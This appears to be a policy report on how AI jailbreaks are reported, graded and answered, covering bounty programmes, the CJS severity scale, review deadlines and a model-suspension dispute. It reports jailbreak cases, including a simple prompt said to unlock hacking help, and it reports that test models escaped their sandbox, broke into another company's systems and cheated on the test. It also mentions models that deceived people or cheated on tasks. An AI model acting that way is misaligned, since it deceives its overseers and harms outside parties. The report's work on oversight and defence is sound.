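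Anthropic opened the Fable 5 programme when the export controls ended. It runs on HackerOne, a commercial platform for reporting security flaws, and accepts jailbreaks that help with hacking. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also report the same technique to other developers, and can publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic also promised that a team would watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

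Anthropic has published a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block, which helps people who find flaws judge whether a result is worth reporting. For example, the company wants to block ransomware and the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't find, but not debugging. Tricks that make the model reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) are out of scope.

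The programme pays nothing for hacking jailbreaks but lets finders publish them. Anthropic's biology bounty pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, but participants may not disclose even a resolved one without the company's consent, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the Fable 5 suspension. The timing supports their explanation, but the difference may also reflect the risk that a published biology jailbreak could do more lasting damage than a hacking one. That risk would justify keeping prompts and answers secret, but hardly a ban on saying that a fixed flaw existed.

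### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is an open-source website that produces one flaw report for many recipients. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could otherwise take a day or more of filling in forms. FLARE-AI's designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

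A reporter using FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves sexual abuse material. The website stops a report about such material and directs the reporter to the authorities. For other reports, the answers determine which further fields appear. Six are compulsory, and a long report has up to 30. The reporter can then download the finished report or choose recipients from a list based on the affected system. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, so someone who broke into it would not find a collection of unfixed flaws.

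One recipient is CERT/CC, the long-established coordinator for software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, a report enters VINCE, CERT/CC's case system, where specialists in software and AI security review it. If they think it necessary, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build on those developers' models. They can also issue a CVE identifier.

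At its launch on 1 July 2026, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Its designers have tested the form with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. Its connections to recipients also need upkeep. According to a notice on the CERT Coordination Center's (CERT/CC) *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, from 17 November 2026 anyone who wants action from CISA must use that agency's own new system. A report sent to CERT/CC's older system therefore no longer counts as a report to CISA.

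### Who should run the desk

The developer is the obvious candidate to receive reports of flaws because it can search its logs for other people using the technique and start on a fix the same day. But it has reasons to play down what it learns. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that companies listen to findings from FAR.AI, the testing organisation Gleave leads, but dispute their severity and do not guarantee that they will act on them. They also cite legal scholars' warning that a written record of a danger might later help people who sue the company. If only the developer receives reports, outsiders cannot tell whether it dismissed a report because it was unfounded or because it was unwelcome.

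CNAS prefers a standing process run by CAISI and the NSA. The two agencies would also meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead. They can compare a technique across several companies' models, including unreleased ones that developers have submitted for testing, and they may know from intelligence whether attackers are already using the technique.

CNAS proposes that the process authorise public disclosure. A finder might hesitate to give the NSA that power, because the agency could have its own use for an unfixed flaw. Developers could also be less willing to report their own jailbreaks if the Commerce Department might respond by restricting the model.

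Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house, which would do four jobs:

- accept reports all year, after checking who the submitters are
- grade them all on the same scale
- notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, under a limited embargo
- pay and credit the finders, and publish figures on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long fixes take.

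CERT/CC already does similar work for software. But a clearing house couldn't force a developer to respond, and the participating developers would pay for the bounties. It would need other income so that an annoyed developer couldn't threaten its budget. The identity checks are sensible for people who want access to dangerous material, but they would deter anonymous finders if they applied to everyone.

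An independent desk seems the best place for outsiders to send reports, provided it immediately forwards every report to the developer and the dangerous ones to the government. The developer would fix the flaw, and CAISI and the NSA would run tests that require unreleased models or secret intelligence. The desk and the developer would each keep a copy of every report, so neither could lose one unnoticed. The executive order of June 2026 provides for a separate clearinghouse, which Anthropic has promised to join and describes as an interagency body for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. It would therefore be better suited to software flaws, such as a hole in a web server, than to prompts that get past a model's refusals.

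### When reports arrive faster than staff can read them

If a desk receives 50 reports a week but can examine only 40, 520 will be waiting after a year, which is 13 weeks' work. If staff take them in order, they will reach a new report of a dangerous jailbreak about three months after it arrives.

Something similar happened at NIST's National Vulnerability Database. Its analysts add details to each new CVE entry, such as a severity score and the affected products, so that organisations can check whether a flaw concerns them. In February 2024 NIST sharply slowed this work, and thousands of entries piled up. By March 2025 it had roughly regained its earlier pace, but submissions had grown by 32% in 2024 and the backlog was still rising. The following month NIST set aside entries from before 2018. New flaws kept getting CVE numbers throughout, so the system would have seemed to be working normally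 to anyone who counted only the numbers issued.

AI will increase the load of reports, because it makes both real and worthless ones easier to produce. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, Anthropic tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings, except for flaws that attackers are already using. A jailbreak desk could ask anyone who runs automated attacks to do the same.

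The desk should also give every report a quick check on the day it arrives. Staff would look for signs that attackers are using the technique, that it is public or that it enables something very dangerous, and would review those reports first. Publishing the number of unexamined reports and the age of the oldest would show whether the desk was keeping up.

### Flaws in systems that belong to everyone

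When a model finds a flaw in a company's software, the report should go to that company. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had a harder case. While testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, which no single company could patch. The remedy is for everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. According to the companies, these methods do not share the weaknesses.

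Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses before they told the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, they wrote that they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when" (Anthropic, 2026). They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Telling a government first was reasonable, since it can press thousands of organisations to change their encryption.

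The public warning went badly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) traces the week's events. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that AI had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the NSA urged organisations to speed up their encryption upgrades and cited private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin fell sharply as investors tried to make sense of the messages.

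These were two separate discoveries, but a reader could easily have concluded that the NSA was hurrying everyone to adopt encryption that AI had just weakened. On Saturday, the companies explained in a joint statement that the secret findings were unrelated to Anthropic's published work. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that by then people online feared that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

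Naming the weakened algorithms might have helped attackers, so there was good reason to keep them secret, but distinguishing the two discoveries would have revealed very little. An intake desk that had given each discovery its own case number could have said in a short notice on Wednesday which one the NSA meant, that it did not affect the post-quantum standards, and what organisations should do.

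Telling one government first also lets it decide when to warn other countries, whose banks may use the same encryption. Because the discovery dates are secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials took days or months to issue the December warning. The desk should record discovery dates even when it can't publish them, and give them to someone with the authority to ask about a delay.

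## Grading a finding and choosing a response

Once testers have reproduced a flaw, someone has to decide how serious it is and what to do about it. In June 2026, officials and Anthropic had no severity scale to refer to when they argued over Amazon's finding. A scale might not have made them agree, but it would have shown whether they disagreed about a fact, such as what other models could do, or about how much that fact should count.

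Reviewers should agree on the grading scale before the first hard case, because once a dispute begins, every choice of criterion helps one side. A developer facing suspension will want to compare its model with rival models, while an official who has just signed an order will prefer to look at what the model could do without safeguards. A scale is also useful for routine reports. When the export controls ended, Anthropic pointed out that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for when to act.

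### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels. CJS-0 is for informational findings, and CJS-1 to CJS-4 run from low severity to critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. A reviewer first scores the jailbreak on four axes.

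| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could get the same help from existing tools | The model does expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | One simple prompt is enough |
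| Discoverability | Finding it takes months, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain is about hacking skill, while ease of weaponisation is about skill at prompting AI models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. Inaccurate answers lower the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists twenty vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify those two.

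The reviewer then adds the four scores. Addition makes sense if each extra point multiplies the danger by the same factor. If each point triples the danger, a jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes would be 3⁴, or 81, times as dangerous as one that scores 0 on every axis. So would a jailbreak that scores 1 on every axis. But the first is a powerful secret technique with one use, and the second is a weak trick that more people could use more widely. They would need different responses, so a reviewer should report all four scores along with the level.

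If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, Anthropic stops scoring and rates it CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a database attack explained in common tutorials, is CJS-0.

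The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but never lower. They might raise it because the model has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, because the developer has no quick fix, or because the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another unfixed jailbreak.

Capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been serious. The same answer today would be graded CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Reviewers should therefore date each grade and reassess the capability gain when they use an old grade to justify a new decision.

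The draft leaves open whether the existing tools a jailbreak is compared with include other companies' jailbroken models. Anthropic's examples of such tools include scanners, public exploit kits and "comparable publicly deployed resources". If jailbroken models count, two developers with equally weak safeguards could each argue that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing. It would be better to compare a jailbreak with what other models do under their normal safeguards, and to grade a weakness that several models share as one finding.

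The draft sets no response time for any level. Anthropic has separately promised to begin deploying preliminary protections immediately after confirming a jailbreak in the most severe class. It gives the example of a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. A jailbreak can reach CJS-4 before anyone has used it in an attack, so the promise may not cover every critical finding.

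Other companies have since taken up the idea. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS, the standard score for software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

### CNAS's alternative

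CNAS proposed its own four axes in June 2026, a few days before Anthropic outlined its criteria:

- universality: whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one field, or for many across several fields
- depth: whether it works for a single reply, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out by itself
- unlocks: how dangerous the resulting answers or actions are, including whether people could get them elsewhere
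- diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

The two scales have a lot in common but could rank the same jailbreaks differently. For example, a published prompt might work for hacking, weapons and sexual content but produce only what anyone could find with a search engine. It would be CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale. On CNAS's axes, it would score highest for universality and diffusion and lowest for unlocks. CNAS gives no formula for combining the axes, so a cautious reviewer might well rank this prompt above a secret jailbreak that gives modest help with one attack. The secret jailbreak would rank higher on Anthropic's scale.

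Depth, or how long a jailbreak keeps working, could also reverse a ranking. A jailbreak that lasts for hours while a model works through a company's network is more dangerous than one that yields a single forbidden answer. The CJS scale accounts for depth only indirectly, because an attack is easier to carry out when the model does more of the work. A jailbreak's depth can change quickly. CNAS recounts that UK AISI jailbroke Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended the method to longer autonomous tasks within days.

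Anthropic's scale separates access from effort better than CNAS's axes do. A published jailbreak that needs an expert and two hundred attempts each time would score high for discoverability and low for ease of weaponisation. A reviewer using CNAS's axes would have to record both facts under diffusion.

### Amazon's finding on both scales

The grades in this table are the author's illustration, not official ratings. They are in words because there is too little public evidence for exact numbers. The first column of grades reflects what officials reportedly believed on 12 June 2026, and the second reflects what later became known.

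| Axis | Officials' belief, 12 June | Later evidence | What changed the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS: capability gain | High | None on the tasks Amazon tried | Weaker models did the same tasks |
| CJS: breadth | High | Low to medium | Known results cover finding flaws and one exploit |
| CJS: ease of weaponisation | High | High, then low | The request was simple, but a new classifier now blocks it |
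| CJS: discoverability | Medium | High | The press published the request |
| CJS: level | CJS-4 | CJS-0 | Capability gain fell to zero |
| CNAS: universality | Many prompts in one field | Several prompts in one field | Known results cover fewer tasks |
| CNAS: depth | Long autonomous tasks | Shorter tasks with human help | An outside expert described the method |
| CNAS: unlocks | Severe harm otherwise out of reach | Help already available elsewhere | Weaker models did the same tasks |
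| CNAS: diffusion | A few skilled teams | Anyone who reads the news | The press published the request |

The later evidence did not lower every score. Lyons (2026), in *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*, reported on 15 June that, according to Katie Moussouris, the jailbreak was the three-word prompt "Fix this code." If so, almost anyone could have used it. But such a plain request also suggests, as Moussouris argued, that Amazon had obtained ordinary programming help. A simple prompt is easy to use, but its simplicity is very little evidence of how dangerous the answers are.

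On the CJS scale, zero capability gain makes the other scores irrelevant. CNAS's axes score diffusion and danger separately, so the wide diffusion still shows. Wide diffusion with low danger would be a reason to fix the filter fairly soon but a poor reason to withdraw the model.

Neither scale matches Anthropic's list of what Fable 5 should block. The list puts exploit development in the second most dangerous of four categories, so Amazon's single exploit looks serious if a reviewer considers only the type of request. The CJS rating is more sensible here, because much weaker models could write the same exploit.

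However, the CJS-0 grade applies only to the tasks Amazon tried, and Moussouris said that these involved known or deliberately planted flaws. A harder test would use the same request on code with difficult, unpublished flaws that weaker models had failed to find. If Fable 5 found them, the capability gain score could rise to the top of its range. Combined with an easy and public technique, that might return the finding to CJS-4, at least until the new classifier blocked it. On the afternoon of 12 June, the evidence supported only a grade of "between CJS-0 and CJS-4, pending a comparison with other models". Such a wide range is hard to act on, but publishing it would have made clear which test to run next.

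### A ladder of responses

CNAS argues that a higher risk calls for a stronger and faster response. Its options for the model itself range from patching the jailbreak, through broader repairs and identity checks, to cutting off public access. The table below adds the steps available before release. Its middle column lists the proposed minimum evidence for each step.

| Response | Evidence it should need | Who can order it |
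|---|---|---|
| Note the finding | Testers have reproduced it, and it adds nothing to existing tools | The developer or the intake desk |
| Improve the filter | It gives attackers some real help, and the developer has measured how much harmless work the new filter blocks | The developer |
| Limit some uses to verified people | The uses are dangerous, defenders need them, and a filter can't tell the two groups apart | The developer |
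| Release in stages | The model is much more capable than earlier ones, and testing of its safeguards is incomplete | The developer, sometimes at officials' request |
| Delay the release | The model has failed a test with a stated pass mark, and a smaller step would not be enough | The developer; Executive Order 14409 gives US officials no such power |
| Withdraw the model | Independent testers have confirmed severe harm beyond what other models allow, and no filter can stop it in time | The developer, the European Commission within the EU, or, if courts accept its use of export law, the US Commerce Department |

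Officials can make an informal request at any step, and companies may find it hard to refuse, as OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6 suggests. A government should therefore record such requests and the evidence for them, as it would for an order.

Limiting access by verified identity can increase access as well as reduce it. Anthropic blocks all Fable 5 users from penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission, and expects to do so until it has better controls for limiting access to "known good actors". A hospital's security team could then regain a tool that the filter had blocked. But independent researchers and small organisations may struggle to prove who they are, and attackers can steal a verified account.

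Before ordering a withdrawal, officials should also consider whether attackers could get the same help from another model. In July 2026, FAR.AI measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. If a reported jailbreak gives attackers only what they could get by spending $300 to jailbreak another model, withdrawing the better-protected model inconveniences its users and barely slows the attackers.

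Help for defenders can begin at any step, and it doesn't require anybody to restrict the model. CNAS suggests that if a jailbreak makes cyberattacks available to more people, the government could help strengthen the likely targets. Suppose a jailbroken model finds a flaw in software that runs water pumps. The developer can block the request, but the flaw will still be there for the next model to find. Officials should tell the software's maker about the flaw, give the people writing the patch access to the same model if necessary, and help water companies install the patch. With an open-weight model, helping defenders may be the only useful response.

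### A delay that the developer chose

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

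A delay at this stage is far less disruptive than a withdrawal, because no customer has built anything on the model yet. OpenAI also didn't have to persuade a court or another company, so it could act on weaker evidence than a government should need. But OpenAI based the decision on its own tests and pass mark. A rival with the same results could have released its model, and the public might never have learned of those results.

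### Who should do the grading

Developers know their models best, but they benefit from giving flaws low severity ratings. They like to advertise that their models have withstood outside attack, so admitting to a universal jailbreak hurts their reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies often grade jailbreaks by rules that outsiders can't see, and that a flaw rated most severe at one company might get little attention at another.

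The CJS scale has a similar problem. Anthropic had defended Fable 5 by saying that other models could do the same things, and within three weeks it published a scale that gives a zero if that defence is true. Measuring what a jailbreak adds is still sensible, and CNAS, which has no stake in Fable 5, also considers whether a capability is already available. But a company shouldn't make the final decisions about a scale that applies to its own products, and neither should an industry body whose members are all developers, since it has much the same interest.

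CNAS would have CAISI and the NSA grade findings, since they can compare several companies' models. However, an agency that has restricted a model has a reason to grade the flaw as severe, because a low grade would make the restriction look like a mistake. An agency that approved a model before release has the opposite incentive, because a severe grade would suggest its testers missed something.

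Outside experts have less at stake but need access to the model and the full report. In June, Anthropic chose the only outside expert known to have read Amazon's findings. Testing organisations can also depend on developers for work. FAR.AI, for example, tests models before release for many of the companies whose products it compares. Even a good outside test can miss things. A few days after FAR.AI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards had held, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, wrote that a universal jailbreak had got the same model to help with cyberattacks.

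The developer and the agency could grade each finding separately, from the same evidence, before either sees the other's scores. If they differ by more than one level, an outside expert would examine only the axes on which they disagree. Testers can settle some of those disagreements by experiment, for example by giving the same task to other models to measure capability gain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that when a developer overrules an independent expert, its leadership should have to approve the decision and the company should count it in published statistics. This would make it easy to spot a company that regularly overruled experts, though it wouldn't prevent a bad grade.

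### Biological dangers and a model's own conduct

The CJS scale would work badly for biology. A jailbreak gets a high score for capability gain if it helps experts and not only beginners, but a major fear with biological weapons is that a model will let a beginner do what a trained virologist already can. The breadth score could also mislead, because a jailbreak that gives complete instructions for one dangerous virus might score zero, even though a single success could kill many people.

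Evidence of biological risk is also harder to get than evidence of hacking risk. A tester can run an exploit on a spare computer and learn in minutes whether it works, but nobody should make a pathogen to check a model's instructions, so graders have to rely on expert judgement and slow studies with human participants. Defenders can't respond with a quick patch either, so it makes sense to restrict a model on weaker evidence than a hacking case would need.

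Some existing scales do cover biology. In March 2026, the AI security group 0DIN expanded its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework to cover chemical and biological threats, among other things. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) explains that each module scores how much prohibited content the model produces from 0 to 100, and that these scores feed into an overall rating from 0 to 10. The scores help compare answers, but a long answer copied from a textbook could score higher than a short sentence that solves an expert's last remaining problem.

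Reviewers could link separate scales by agreeing on how much harm the top level represents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. Reviewers could apply that threshold to a virus or to an attack on banks. But they would have to forecast the harm, so they would still need tests specific to each field to estimate how likely it is.

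Jailbreak scales are least useful when the danger comes from the model's own conduct. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. According to the company's preliminary account, summarised in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the models broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Most of the CJS axes would not apply to this incident, because there was no outside attacker to gain a capability and no secret prompt to discover.

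Testers can measure how often a model misbehaves, but frequency is a poor guide to severity. A model that often fakes the result of a minor software test may do less harm than one that breaks into another company once. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists the share of runs in which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The figure for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026 was 8% across 25 scenarios. A grader should also consider what the model had access to, whether it concealed what it did, and whether staff could have stopped it in time. Since no outsider's prompt caused the problem, the developer would usually need to remove some of the model's permissions, contain it better or retrain it.

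*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a government hazard scale that would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write it within six months and test it against real incidents. It would follow the way the United States already sorts nuclear facilities and biological laboratories into levels, each with its own required protections. The scale would grade models rather than individual jailbreaks. It could set in advance how strong a model's safeguards must be, and reviewers could then grade each new finding by how far it weakens those safeguards.

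## Setting deadlines and what happens when they pass

A correct grade is of little use if it arrives after the developer has released the model or attackers have copied the jailbreak. A government therefore has to limit how long officials may spend on a submitted model, how long anyone may take to answer a reported flaw, and how long a developer may wait before telling the authorities about an incident. These limits apply to different people. The 30-day period in Executive Order 14409 covers only submitted models, so it did not indicate how long Anthropic should have had to answer Amazon's finding in June 2026.

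The table gives a recommended rule for each clock.

| Clock | What starts it | What may pause it | What follows if it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a submitted model | A complete submission with working access | The developer changes the model or takes it offline | The developer may release, unless the office has issued one extension with reasons |
| Answer to a reported flaw | The report's arrival | A question that only the reporter can answer | An outside expert takes over the case, and other affected developers get a warning |
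| Developer's report of an incident | Reasonable suspicion that one has happened | Nothing, since details can follow later | A penalty |

The rules should define precisely when a review starts. A developer could use up the review period by sending an incomplete package if the period began when the developer announced a submission, while officials could delay the start indefinitely if it began only when they were satisfied. The office could instead have two working days to list anything missing, and the review period would then start automatically once the developer had supplied it.

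Small corrections to the paperwork shouldn't pause the countdown to the deadline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes the models' tests and safeguards, already listed corrections two days after launch, mostly minor ones such as wrong labels on figures. A change to the weights or classifiers is more serious, because earlier test results may no longer apply.

### How the American window became 30 days

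In May 2026, the White House drafted an order under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before its wider release. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* quotes the leaked draft's stated purpose, to "strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". Gold's CNN report, *Trump could sign AI executive order as soon as Thursday*, says some AI companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days.

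The best argument for 90 days is that defenders need time to act on what a review finds. If a model can discover serious flaws in the software that runs hospitals, officials have to warn the software's makers, who then have to write and distribute patches. The PHP maintainers planned to release their fixes 72 days after Calif's report. A 30-day review that began with such a discovery would end long before the patch was ready.

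The companies objected mostly to mandatory testing. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, they argued that it would slow American innovation, favour Chinese competitors that faced no such requirement, and set a precedent for government gatekeeping. The Next Web describes the 90-day draft as mandatory, but Gizmodo's copy and CNN's sources describe it as voluntary. A voluntary scheme could still have these effects if companies were afraid to refuse. The legal affairs site Lawfare reports that David Sacks purportedly raised this concern with President Trump on the morning of the planned signing. Trump called off the signing and said the order "could've been a blocker", according to a CNN story carried by the television station KRDO.

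A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said that Sacks then secured the 30-day window and a voluntary framework, while others pushed to make it mandatory. The lobbying firm BGR compared the May draft with the signed order and found only one other notable difference, a change in how agencies consult the Commerce Department. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the result "a minor win" for the industry. None of these accounts gives a technical reason for choosing 30 days, so the number was probably a political compromise.

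The pace of releases supports the companies' case against 90 days. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Fable 5.1, is dated 1 September, 84 days later. For a 90-day review of Fable 5.1 to end on that date, it would have had to begin on 3 June, six days before Fable 5 was released. Anthropic would have needed to finish Fable 5.1 by then or release it later.

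A longer window could also keep other governments waiting. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported in May that it was still unclear whether companies could share a model with allied countries during the 90 days. The signed order doesn't resolve this, and by September the White House and UK AISI were in dispute over it.

The text in the Federal Register allows access for "up to 30 days", so the government can't count on having that long. A developer that handed over a model ten days before giving it to partners would still fit the wording. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* points out that the order also doesn't specify what happens if a review finds a national security concern. The framework that officials completed in August may settle these points, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*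 reported that the White House had not released it, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found it still unpublished on 13 October.

### What testers can do in the time

Testers can often find a serious way past a model's safeguards well within any of the proposed windows. UK AISI took hours or days to do so for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Even a 14-day review would therefore leave time to tell the developer about a bypass and test a first repair. Finding nothing in 14 days is much weaker evidence about the safeguards, because attackers have no deadline and may learn of a better method after the review ends.

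Measuring what a model can do takes longer. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers testers can check, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

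At that rate, the leading time horizon grows by about 9% in 14 days, 21% in 30 days and 77% in 90 days. A model that was ahead of its rivals at the start of a 90-day review could be well behind them by the end.

The same growth makes testing harder. Once a model completes nearly every task in a test, testers can tell only that its ability is above the test's range. They then need longer tasks and must time skilled people on each one. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers a set of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people complete each task would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

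The next table compares this work with other jobs a review might include, assuming the specialists work eight-hour days. The repair time comes from Anthropic's classifier for Fable 5, and the patching time comes from the PHP case.

| Job | Within 14 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a serious bypass (hours to days) | Often | Often | Often |
| Train a classifier against one technique (under three weeks) | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
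| Patch a difficult flaw in widely used software (72 days) | No | No | Yes |
| Time people on 50 tasks of 32 hours, twice each | With 40 specialists | With about 19 | With about 6 |

An office should therefore prepare its long tasks before a model arrives and use the review itself to run them.

Some abilities are slow to measure because people have to judge the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The result suggests that a review office can't yet save much time by asking models to invent its tests.

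Outside testers can't always substitute for a government review. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its limited capacity may delay its measurements until some time after a model's release, and that it may skip some models.

More access doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain. Reviewers with 30 days will sometimes have to report that they don't know, so the rules need to cover that outcome.

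### What happens when a review runs out of time

Governments faced this problem long before AI. American rules on encryption exports, mergers and new drugs deal with it in different ways.

| Regime | Normal period | Extra time | If officials have not acted by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification of certain encryption products for export | 30 days from the request | Days on which the Commerce Department puts the request on hold don't count | The company may export to most customers without an individual licence |
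| Large mergers | 30 days from filing, or 15 for a cash tender offer | One request for more information, usually extending the wait to 30 days after the companies comply | The companies may merge, though the government can still sue |
| New drugs | A target of 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs | Usually three months, after a major addition to the application | The drug stays off the market |

KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* explained in 2008 that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within a target period, but that no law required it to do so. For many new drugs, that period now starts 60 days after the company applies.

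The encryption rule is the closest match, since it covers security-sensitive technology and gives the government the same 30 days. Allowing release when the deadline passes forces officials to review the most worrying cases first, because they lose the chance to intervene if they do nothing. But a dangerous model could also be released because a tester was ill or a computer failed.

The drug rule avoids that danger, but the applicant bears the burden of every delay. An AI agency with this rule could block a model indefinitely without giving a reason. The rule would also amount to compulsory preclearance, which section 3 of the American order doesn't authorise. Officials can still ask a company to wait, as they did with GPT-5.6.

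The merger rule is the best starting point, because officials get more time only if they ask for it. But the companies often need months to supply the information, so the extension has no fixed end. An AI review office should get one extension of up to 14 days, and only if it names the danger it suspects and the test it still needs to run. If the extension runs out, the developer could release the model unless officials used a separate legal power, with the evidence that power requires.

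Open-weight models justify a longer extension, perhaps 30 days, because nobody can recall the weights after release. In a voluntary system, the developer would have to accept the extension in its testing agreement before the review began, when neither side knew the result.

Releasing a model after the deadline shouldn't count as passing the review. The office should give the developer a list of the tests it finished and the tests it didn't, and explain why it didn't finish them. Otherwise a company could advertise an incomplete review as a clean one.

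### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Reviewers may also make worse decisions as a deadline approaches. The best-known evidence comes from the FDA, which agreed in 1992 to review drugs faster in exchange for the power to collect substantial fees from drug companies. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared later safety problems in drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with those in drugs it approved at other times. These problems included withdrawals from the market and new "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label. In the original figures, 14% of the near-deadline drugs had such problems, compared with 3% of the others.

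The FDA replied that it couldn't reproduce the results. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA deputy director, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Officials also said they had recently authorised managers to miss a deadline if necessary.

Carpenter published corrected figures a few months later. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives them as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, for approvals between 1993 and 2005. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said many were missing from the FDA's own records too.

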